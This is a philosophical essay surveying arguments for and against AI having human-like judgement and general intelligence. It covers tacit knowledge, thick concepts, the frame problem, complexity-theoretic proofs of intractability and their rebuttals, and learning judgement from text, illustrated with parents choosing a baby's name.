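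Some philosophers put more weight on conscious experience. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that current AI systems cannot feel pain, joy, fear or love, and have no sense of their place in the world. She objects to calling a system "superhuman" just because it solves problems faster, when it lacks empathy and moral intelligence. If she is right about feelings, the fourth step of the argument holds, but the second does not follow, because a system without feelings might still be able to tell what matters to people who have them.

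### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, based his criticism of AI on how people become skilled. In 1980 he and his brother Stuart described five levels of performance: beginner, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. According to Communications of the ACM, beginners can only follow explicit rules that ignore the context. Experts know typical situations so well that they act without rules, an ability they gain only through practice, often with a coach. For example, a new naming consultant might tell everyone to avoid the ten most popular names, while an experienced one might hear a mother pause before saying that Ruth is fine, and ask about her mother-in-law.

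The brothers gave two reasons why machines could not become experts: experts do not rely on rules, and machines have no biological bodies. The first reason counts against programs built from rules that experts wrote. It is less persuasive against neural networks, because nobody gives them rules for the task. The column replies that algorithms still produce a network's outputs. That is true, but those algorithms specify how to multiply and add the numbers in the network, and they contain no rule for when a pause means reluctance. Similarly, the cells in a consultant's brain obey the laws of physics, but nobody concludes that she judges names by following rules.

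Strong players of the board game Go often choose moves they cannot fully justify in words, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Machines can therefore match at least one skill that experts cannot reduce to rules. But AlphaGo could learn from the results of its games because each game of Go has a clear winner, and the parents' choice produces no such result.

The argument from the body is harder to assess. When Sophie Kihm works out which name her clients want, she probably relies on their voices and faces as well as their words. A chatbot that receives only text lacks this information, though a microphone and a camera would supply some of it. A body also makes mistakes painful, which is perhaps the best reason for thinking skill depends on having a stake. A consultant who has steered a couple towards a name they came to hate will remember the mistake and listen more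 carefully to the next couple.

Training corrects a network's mistakes without any pain. But people choose how to measure the network's error, as Roitblat emphasises. The consultant has to work out for herself what went wrong, and her regret gives her a reason to do so. Whether a machine could do the same without regret depends on whether AI systems can set up problems for themselves.

Dreyfus wrote in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* that talking to computers in ordinary language was "not in principle impossible", but that there were good reasons to doubt whether the techniques of the time would ever get close. People now talk to computers this way every day, using different techniques. His doubts about the older techniques may well have been justified, but they are evidence against the newer ones only if those share the same weakness.

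Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe a change that the Dreyfus model gives no reason to expect. They argue that generative AI, for now, puts less pressure on the embodied skills of craftspeople than on knowledge work done at computers. Novices can now produce expert-level work there without developing the usual skills, and many practitioners supervise work they could not do themselves. If so, neither the person nor the machine needs to have gone through the model's five levels to produce expert-level results in these fields. Someone still has to take responsibility for the results, and that may be the part that requires having something at stake.

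### Tacit knowledge and the Cyc project

Dreyfus's experts have tacit knowledge, which means they know how to do or recognise things that they cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up by saying that we know more than we can tell. In *Turing's Mistake* (2027), Peter Denning, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual memory, regards tacit knowledge as the main obstacle to AGI. He blames Turing for two beliefs that have shaped AI research since 1950, namely that intelligence can exist without a body and that an imitation game can confirm its presence.

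The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that Denning thinks elude machine learning. All of them affect the choice between Ruth and Isla, but each leaves some trace in what people write or record.

| Denning's domain | Example from the parents' choice | Where a machine might find traces of it |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | A baby cannot object to her name, but a teenager can | Ordinary writing, which takes this for granted |
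| Daily interactions with other people and the environment | Knowing when to stop asking about the mother-in-law | Recorded conversations |
| Feelings and perceptions | What the father feels when he hears "Ruth" | His words, voice and face, which reveal only part of it |
| Performance skills | Drawing out a client who is unsure | Recordings of consultants at work |
| Social and historical culture | What it means in this community to name a child after the dead | Letters, novels and obituaries |

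Denning calls his central argument the representation problem. A computer can process only data and instructions that have a physical encoding. Tacit knowledge is hard to encode, because people cannot explain it and do not know what to measure in the body to find it. He concludes that computers cannot acquire it.

The difficulty is that "encoding" knowledge can mean writing it down as statements or recording what people do when they use it. Denning's example is a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. A microphone can still record the music, and sensors could record the movements of the bow. A network might learn from these recordings even though nobody has put the violinist's knowledge into words. Denning answers that a robot without a biological body could imitate the playing and still not grasp how the music feels to the musician or the audience. This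 may be true, but it concerns feeling, whereas the original claim was that machines cannot acquire the skill.

The column in Communications of the ACM applies the same reasoning to text. Language models learn from what people have written, and people cannot write about knowledge they don't know they have, so the models are unlikely to infer it. But writing can reveal knowledge that the writer never mentions. English speakers say "a lovely old stone house", not "a stone old lovely house", though few could state the rule. Every text that follows the rule is evidence of it, and language models follow it too. Text reveals much less about knowledge that rarely affects what people write, such as how to hold a violin bow.

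Denning also weakens his argument by conceding that he expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people will be unable to understand. If so, computers can contain knowledge that nobody has put into words, and the representation problem does not rule out tacit knowledge in machines. He then needs another reason why machines' tacit knowledge could never overlap with ours. He suggests that ours is embodied, but he also admits that how people hold tacit knowledge "is largely a mystery", which makes it hard to be sure that a machine could not acquire it in another way. The publisher's description of *Turing's Mistake* is also unclear about how strong the conclusion is, since it states that machines can never have tacit knowledge and then that those who seek AGI have "a long wait ahead".

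Denning's historical evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. After 40 years it contained 25 million facts, but these were not enough to make expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists, as good as the specialists. Denning concludes that people cannot state much of what makes them experts.

The failure has at least two other explanations. One is that there are too many facts to enter. In The New Atlantis, Hasselberger lists things he knows about his coffee mug, including that it will hold a handful of batteries and was not involved in the French Revolution, and he could have continued indefinitely. Another is that the system could not pick out the relevant facts, which is part of what philosophers call the frame problem. When a gust of wind ruffles Hasselberger's papers, the only relevant fact about the mug is that it can serve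 as a paperweight.

All three explanations apply to a machine that receives its knowledge as a list of statements. Trained networks learn from examples that nobody has turned into facts or rules, so Cyc's failure is weak evidence about what they can learn. The failure does refute the idea that common sense is just a very long list of statements, and Denning is right to reject that idea.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises two recent positions on whether language models have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) argues that they can acquire it in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, although Davies himself denied that neural networks could. His definition concerns a system's internal structure and does not require a body or a stake. The internal states must have meaning and a form that the processing responds to. Cases that follow one pattern must also, roughly, have a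 common cause inside the system. Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine would fail this last condition because it stores every reply separately.

Collins and Thorne (2026) are more sceptical. They argue that scientists use collective tacit knowledge to decide which papers to take seriously, that small, closed groups of experts form this knowledge by talking to one another, and that language models cannot currently reach it. A family is also a small, closed group whose members mostly talk, so much of what the name Ruth means to this one may never have been written down. However, a human consultant would also depend on the parents to describe the family's conversations, and the parents could describe them to a chatbot too. A consultant in the same room might still notice things the parents didn't think to mention.

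### Using a value word without holding the value

Hasselberger has a different explanation of what machines lack. He agrees with Larson that abduction is important, but points out that it aims at something definite, such as the correct explanation of a clue. Much of what people do has no aim that anyone could specify in advance. Two strangers might start talking in a lift to pass the time, find a shared interest, and take the conversation in a direction neither expected. To follow such a conversation, they need thick concepts such as betrayal, guilt and generosity.

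He gives two reasons why AI systems cannot master these concepts by sorting examples. First, people know love and guilt by feeling them, and would not fully learn what the words mean without some idea of how such feelings affect a life. Second, people can understand these concepts more or less deeply. A reader of *Othello* may come to ask whether Othello loves Desdemona or is only infatuated with her, and would not find the answer in statistics on human behaviour.

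Combined with McDowell's view that no neutral description determines where a thick concept applies, this gives a more precise argument. Suppose the mother comes round to Ruth because she finds it dignified, and a few years later the couple need a name for a second daughter. Ruth is old, plain and biblical, but so is Dorcas, which many English speakers find comical. Eleanor is neither plain nor biblical, yet the mother may find it dignified too. Part of the dignity of Ruth, for her, may come from how the grandmother bore her last illness. The argument would then be:

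1. Someone who has mastered the word "dignified" can apply it to new cases.
2. No neutral description picks out all and only the things that are dignified.
3. So anyone who applies the word correctly must be guided by its evaluative point, which is roughly what makes such things worthy of respect.
4. Only someone who shares the outlook behind the word can be guided by that point.
5. A machine has no outlook, so it will go wrong in new cases.

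The third step does not strictly follow from the second, since a network might still find a pattern that no speaker could state. But the fourth step is the weakest, because it conflicts with Williams's point about insightful observers. For example, an ethnographer might live in and study a village where people consider it shameful to let a guest leave hungry. She could learn to tell which actions her neighbours will call shameful, including actions she has never seen, while privately thinking that the code is unfair to the poor.

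The ethnographer does not undermine McDowell's own argument. The outsider in his example had no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word "chaste", whereas the ethnographer understands the village's morality and rejects it. McDowell's example shows that a user of the concept has to understand the outlook behind it. It does not support the further claim that the user must share that outlook.

Defenders of the argument can replace the fourth step with a weaker one, that only a being with some values of its own can understand anyone else's. No human observer, including the ethnographer, is a counterexample to this claim, because they all have values to draw on. This also makes Hasselberger's first reason hard to test on people.

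The nearest human comparison may be people who have been blind from birth. They do not know what red looks like, but they can learn much of the concept from conversation, including that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is a warm colour, and can use the words sensibly with sighted people. Perhaps a machine can partly understand shame and dignity in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, since blind people have their own experience of warmth, tomatoes and much else, and a machine may have nothing comparable to build on.

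The most direct test would be to give a system many examples of how a particular family or community uses a word like "dignified", and then ask it about new cases. Success would show that the argument contains a mistake, even if nobody could find it. Researchers have already tested AI systems on moral judgements more generally. Testing a system's judgements is fairer than asking whether it really understands dignity, which can turn into a dispute about the word "understand".

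Hasselberger's second reason, about depth, is a better guide to what good interpretation involves. The father says he wants to name the baby Ruth out of gratitude, but on reflection he might admit that he feels guilty about visiting his mother too seldom in her last year. An adviser who took "gratitude" at face value would miss this, and so would a system that merely predicted which word he was likely to use. But this is a reason to demand more of an interpretation, whoever offers it. Readers can assess an essay on *Othello* without knowing whether its author has ever been jealous, and the father can recognise that a suggestion about his guilt is true without knowing where it came from.

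### Ability and entitlement

In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, just as they can flip coins in very sophisticated ways, and that their decisions might even be correct. He argued that they still "ought not be given such tasks", a claim that does not depend on the arguments above.

Among people too, the ability to judge well is separate from the right to decide. A law professor watching a trial may reach a better verdict than the judge but has no right to sentence anyone, while an incompetent judge has that right until someone removes her. A grandmother who predicted exactly which name would make the parents happiest would still not be entitled to register it. Weizenbaum's claim is about entitlement, so no test result could refute it, and it is not evidence that AGI would judge badly.

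According to Just Tech's summary, Weizenbaum held that computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. If compassion is valuable because it leads to better decisions, the objection would no longer hold once a machine decided better without it. It would be harder to overcome if people had a right to be judged by someone who knows what a punishment is like and whom they can reproach. Weizenbaum's article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) is subtitled "How does one insult a machine?" A defendant who calls a judge cruel may make her ashamed, but the same words would not shame a computer.

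If a machine's sentences were more consistent than those of human judges, following this principle would mean that some defendants received unjust sentences so that a person could pass them. Weizenbaum's supporters must either accept this or let the machine advise a judge who remains free to disagree. Advice would avoid most of the difficulty in the parents' case, because they can consult ChatGPT about Ruth and Isla and still make the choice themselves. It is less reassuring in a busy court, where a judge may approve whatever the machine recommends.

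In The New Atlantis, Hasselberger worries that people are giving AI systems authority in courtrooms and hospitals because of their supposed accuracy and fairness, even though the systems do not understand human affairs. He also worries that people will lose control over their lives in the process. Better systems would ease the first worry but add to the second, because people would have more reason to stop using their own judgement.

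## The argument that relevance and context cannot be computed

Even a machine that cares about nothing could help the parents if it could tell which facts are relevant to their choice. Some critics argue that computers cannot do this either. They think finding relevant facts is not a computation, that it depends on a brain too complex to model, or that learning to do it would take longer than any computer could run.

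### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, while trying to represent actions in logic. They had to tell a program what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about things that stay the same. Philosophers later used the term for a broader problem, which Cyc may have run into, of deciding which of countless facts bear on a case without checking them all.

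Suppose a program that advises the parents stores 1,000 facts about their family, and the mother's cousin announces that she will call her own baby Isla. Checking the facts one at a time is quick, but many of them matter only in combination. The cousin's choice is hardly a problem if she lives abroad and never visits, but it is one if the two families share a house every summer, unless the parents like the idea of two Islas. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Just 50 facts form over 10<sup>15</sup> groups of all sizes, which would take a program about 36 years to check at a million groups a second.

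Any rule for ignoring facts seems to need exceptions, and the exceptions depend on other facts. For example, a programmer could tell the program to ignore obviously irrelevant facts, such as the price of parking at the hospital. But if the father's parents stayed away from the birth because of that price, and the mother took offence, the price helps to explain why she dislikes the name Ruth.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frame problem to argue against computational theories of the mind. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates his argument in computer science terms. On this version, solving the frame problem exactly is intractable in general, meaning roughly that the work grows too fast for any computer to keep up. But Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy reads him as saying only that human-level language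 may be intractable for machines.

People could not compute an exact solution either. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the Tractable Cognition thesis, a common assumption in cognitive science that people have only the mental abilities their limited resources can support in a realistic time. If so, people must find relevant facts by methods that sometimes fail. For example, parents occasionally register a child's name before noticing what the initials spell. A machine therefore needs only a method that is good enough, and the number of possible combinations does not show that no such method exists.

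Language models use one such method. When a model processes a word, it calculates a weight for each earlier word in the text, which determines how much that word contributes to the next stage. One round of weighting for a text of n words takes roughly n²/2 comparisons, or about 500,000 for 1,000 words. The model repeats the weighting over many layers, each working on the results of the one before, so later layers can respond to combinations of words. Training determines how the model assigns the weights. If a parent mentions both the cousin's baby and the shared summers, a model can connect them. It may still focus on the wrong detail, but the method shows that a system can respond to relevant combinations without searching through every possible combination.

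### Uses that nobody can list

Other critics think the problem arises before any search begins, because the possibilities are not fixed. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), argue that nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing in advance. Jaeger and colleagues, in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), argue that finding what is relevant is not a computation.

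The plastic wristband a hospital puts on a newborn illustrates the first claim. It is meant to identify the baby, but her parents might later keep it as a memento, use it as a bookmark or check it to settle an argument about her date of birth. Its possible uses depend on what else is in the house and what people there want, and both keep changing. A name has open-ended uses too. The name Ruth might serve as a peace offering between two families, or give the girl something to talk about with an elderly neighbour who shares it.

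The argument for a limit on computers also requires the premise that a program can only consider possibilities that someone has defined for it. What is relevant often depends on what a person could do with the things at hand. If no definition covers everything a person could do, the program will always miss some possibilities, and something other than a program must notice them.

The added premise is doubtful. There is no complete list of English sentences either, but a short program can produce new ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can produce about 10<sup>94</sup> different strings of 20 items, and some of these describe uses that nobody has thought of yet. The hard part is choosing a description that fits the situation. The parents do not go through a list of uses for the wristband to do this, and the lack of a list does not show that a computer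 cannot do it often enough to be useful.

If people are not computers, as Jaeger and colleagues maintain, this argument does not rule out human judgement. But they then need evidence that people find uses that no computation could find, not just uses that nobody had listed. The performance of language models does not settle the matter either. A chatbot that suggests sewing the wristband into a quilt may be drawing on the many texts about quilts and keepsakes. A harder test would use an unfamiliar object and a need that arose only that day. Defenders could reply that even a good answer describes a use only for a reader who has needs, but that returns to the argument that judgement requires having something at stake.

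### Conversation as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that the obstacle is mathematical. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and hold that nobody will ever build one. They believe that Dreyfus was right about the AI of his day, but they rely on the theory of complex systems where he relied on philosophy. In simplified form, their argument is:

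1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

A complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, has a long memory, so its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Averaging over many times and places also loses information about it. Conversation has both features. The mother's silence when she hears "Ruth" may go back to a remark at her wedding, and the average meaning of a thousand other people's silences would be a poor guide to hers. Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for AGI. They argue that developers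 could not even begin to collect the data needed to train a network that responds appropriately throughout any conversation. They expect machines to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or to miss a pun.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, doubts that Landgrebe and Smith have shown AGI to be impossible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) points out that their claim that mathematics "cannot" model complex systems could mean either that nobody now knows a method or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith intend the second meaning and compare their claim to the halting problem. Computer scientists have proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction.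 Rapaport finds no such derivation in the book, which cites the failures of known methods and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

Landgrebe and Smith had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that a solution would require discoveries more far-reaching than differential calculus, and that no such discoveries were in sight. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. His reply is enough to defeat a claim of impossibility, but it gives no reason to expect the discoveries soon.

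Rapaport's criticism of the second premise is more damaging, because it applies even if the mathematics never improves. He distinguishes emulating a person, which means reproducing how the person arrives at an answer, from simulating a person, which only requires producing the same answers by any method. He argues that AGI needs only simulation, and only within the range of human ability, which is wide. Landgrebe and Smith also count steam engines and computers as complex systems, and engineers build those without a complete mathematical analysis.

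Landgrebe and Smith also reject approximate models because, they say, the results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Suppose that a model's prediction of a conversation is 1% wrong at first and the error doubles with every exchange. After seven exchanges the error is over 100%, which would ruin a forecast of the whole conversation. But an adviser does not need such a forecast, because the adviser hears each of the mother's answers and can start again from there. Similarly, meteorologists cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day six months ahead, but they can simulate realistic weather for that time of year.

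The argument as a whole does not rule out human judgement, since a person uses a brain without having to model it, but one part of it would. Landgrebe and Smith object that an AI system would have to cope with surroundings shaped by complex systems. Rapaport replies that people have to do this too, and manage with incomplete models of the world. He cites Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that thinking and computing both work only because they leave things out. People also miss puns and sometimes respond badly in emergencies.

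The book went on sale in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models now hold open-ended conversations with very large numbers of people, and they often recognise a pun or an urgent request for help. This is strong evidence against the claim that developers could not begin to collect enough data. It does not show that a model can respond well throughout every conversation, which was the book's standard, but people do not meet that standard either. Rapaport thinks these models only appear to reason and revise their beliefs, and that AGI would need to combine them with other methods, so his reply to the book does not depend on a high opinion of them.

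### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer the kind of proof that Rapaport found missing. They argue that nobody can create human-like AI in a realistic time by training it on data. Unlike Jaeger and his colleagues, they grant that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that an algorithm for human-like behaviour exists. They claim that the difficulty lies in finding it.

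A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, and intractable otherwise. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer performing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish the second. Van Rooij and colleagues show that their problem is "NP-hard", which makes it intractable if P ≠ NP, or roughly, if some problems have solutions that are easy to check but not easy to find. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

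The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n zeros and ones, with something a person did in it. The examples come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair occurs. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that are human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

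P(A(s) is in B<sub>s</sub>) ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 20 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², A would have to succeed at least 20.01% of the time. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program may also be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

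The other assumptions are generous too. Her examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and the program she is looking for may itself run quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

The proof relies on a result about a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of n zeros and ones, each with a label that is 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short and efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

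1. Suppose that a tractable method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give M the examples.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples, and count how often it predicts the label.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds in only one run out of 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.00004.
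5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
6. This procedure is tractable and almost always right. But Hirahara showed that no tractable procedure can do this, so M cannot exist.

They conclude that AI systems produced in the next few decades will at best be "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

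### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the second step is invalid. He points out that the letter D stands for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on the arbitrary strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

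If M has to work for every distribution, the proof is valid. But it then shows only that no method can learn every efficiently computable pattern from examples, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and parents who name a daughter Ruth often have a relative called Ruth. The standard examples of unlearnable patterns come from cryptography, where designers scramble the data on purpose. Nobody has shown that what people say and do is scrambled in this way.

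Guerzhoy supports the objection by applying the proof to other tasks. The mathematics would not change if human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even apply to the trivial task of learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

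One possible repair to the argument is that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, so the record of human behaviour may include the results of calculations that no machine could learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that the record might also include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. Removing those steps might create an unlearnable task, but van Rooij and colleagues would then have to explain why that task matters. Nobody expects a machine to learn a secret code from the coded messages alone, and a machine that can't do so may still judge names well.

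Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But his objection seems decisive against their claim to have proved AGI intractable. To repair the proof, they would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn.

Guerzhoy's paper has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. The disagreement continues with little direct debate. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the intractability of human-level AI as an established result, and its main text does not mention his objection.

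### Whether the proof applies to people

The proof is about learning from behaviour, so it does not imply that a person who already has good judgement needs an unrealistic amount of time to use it. But children learn how to behave partly from what other people do, and they could not if learning this from examples were intractable for every learner. Presumably their brains have evolved to favour some patterns over others, a preference that computer scientists call an inductive bias. Engineers build such biases into machines too. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images. A repaired proof would have to show that no engineer could find a suitable bias for human behaviour, and Guerzhoy accepts that perhaps nobody will find one.

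In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy extended this reasoning to evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something extremely improbable happened here. He thinks it is easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

This overlooks a third possibility. Evolution produced creatures that survived, and whatever they did became human behaviour, so it had no existing pattern to match. Ingenia has to match a pattern that already exists, which might be much harder. An AGI need not match that pattern as closely as she must. It has to solve the problems that people solve, but it could do so in ways that no person would. The parents' adviser is an intermediate case, because it can reason in ways that no person would but has to understand what this family means by what they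 say and what they leave unsaid.

### How language models compare with Ingenia's standard

The proof also covers approximate success, because Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even this standard. That is hard to believe of language models, at least in conversation. There are 10<sup>40</sup> ways to string together ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even if 10<sup>24</sup> of these were sensible replies to the father's question about Ruth, random guessing would find one only once in 10<sup>16</sup> attempts. A model that replied sensibly one time in ten would succeed 10<sup>15</sup> times as often as random guessing.

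Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. This may be true, but their formula weights each situation by how often it occurs. With n = 100 there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible situations, and nearly all of them will never occur. A system could fail in most of them and still behave acceptably 99% of the time.

The theorem is about the hardest distributions and how difficulty grows with n, so the success of language models does not refute it. Conversation is also only part of human behaviour. But the models' success does suggest that ordinary conversation is not one of the hardest cases, at least at the lengths people normally use. Good average performance may still not be enough for a family. A model could answer most questions about names sensibly and still miss the one remark at a wedding that explains why this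 mother refuses to name a daughter Ruth.

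## The argument that judgement can be learned from human language

The mother may never have told anyone about the remark at her wedding, but many people have written about remarks like it. They usually want readers to understand them, so they explain in memoirs, letters, advice columns and online forums why a name moved them, why a gift felt like an insult, or why they refused an invitation. Developers have trained language models on more of this writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and some researchers think a system can learn judgement from it.

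Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, traces the idea to Turing's 1950 paper. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls that Turing thought nobody could write down all the rules for answering questions, and proposed a "child machine" that a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. Brockman hopes such a machine could help with problems people have failed to solve, including how to get along better as a society. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he also says that the debate about how far text models can go is over, and that they will lead to AGI.

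The argument for learning judgement from text starts from the claim that what people write depends on what they want and value, so a system that predicts their writing well must keep track of both. It can then apply what it has learned to people it has never encountered. If its judgements match those of sensible people across many new cases, that is enough for it to count as judging. This last step is a philosophical claim, while the others are claims about what training produces.

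### What prediction rewards

During training, a model gives a probability to each possible next word. If the word that actually follows had probability p, the model's error is −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, and training reduces the average error. Suppose a memoir reads "He wanted to call her Ruth, and I smiled", and the next words reveal whether the writer was pleased or was hiding her annoyance. If both are equally common, a model that ignores the rest of the memoir can only give each a probability of 1/2, which costs it 1 bit. Another model uses the earlier chapters to give one of them a probability of 0.9, and is right nine times out of ten. Its average error is

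−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Training therefore favours the second model. To make its prediction, that model has to use whatever in the earlier chapters indicates whether the woman is pleased or annoyed, such as how her mother-in-law treated her and how much she minded.

The claim that a good predictor *must* track values is still too strong. A superficial clue, such as the writer changing the subject, might work almost as well. Tracking values also improves prediction very little within a single text. If the memoir has 50,000 words and the average error is 3 bits per word, saving half a bit reduces the total error by less than 0.001 per cent. The savings add up only because the same understanding of resentment helps to predict what people write about weddings, gifts and funerals. Models are therefore likely to learn common concerns well, and to learn much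 less about what matters only to a small community or a single family.

Predicting what people would say also differs from saying what is wise. Many people on a forum would tell the mother to get over it, and a model that predicts forum posts well would give the same advice. Developers try to correct this by training models further on the answers people prefer. The result then depends on whose preferences they use, but a human adviser also has to learn which advice to imitate.

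Brockman gives a modest example of learning outperforming written rules. OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions for its models on how to do things at the company. He told Stratechery that some of these now make GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, perform worse, because it finds better approaches by itself. This is one company's report about its own product, and it concerns office and engineering work. But it fits Dreyfus's view that experts stop relying on rules, which he thought no machine could do.

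### The case that AI already has general intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026) that current language models already have general intelligence. The four researchers, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (strong performance within those domains).

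They do not think general intelligence has an exact threshold. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. In a summary for the University of California, Erika Johnson explains that they also reject the common requirements that a generally intelligent system be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass people.

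Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

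The evidence is strongest where examiners can check the answers. Olympiad problems have correct solutions, but no comparable test exists for the practical reasoning the parents need. Conversational tests are a poor substitute. Johnson cites a 2025 study in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Because the model scored higher than real people, the score cannot measure how human it was. It measures the impression the model made, and a charming adviser can still give bad advice. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus shares Roitblat's doubts about benchmarks and adds that definitions based on them have lost the generality that "AGI" originally implied.

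Chen and colleagues also answer several objections, which Daily Nous and its readers quote at length.

**Understanding.** Critics say that language models have no model of the world and so do not understand it. Chen and colleagues reply that to have a world model, a system only needs to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They add that we never look inside other people's heads, but infer their understanding from what they say and do. In the parents' case, the system could be asked whether the mother would still object to Ruth if her mother-in-law had apologised for the remark. A system that answered many such questions correctly about unfamiliar families would have much of what an interpreter needs, whether or not we call that understanding.

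**Embodiment.** They point out that people would consider an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Will Conner, a commenter on the site, objects that Hawking still had a body, and that bodies are supposed to matter because they let a creature respond to feedback from its surroundings. Hawking also grew up among other people before he became ill. His case shows that someone can exercise judgement with very little movement, but not that anyone could acquire it without a body.

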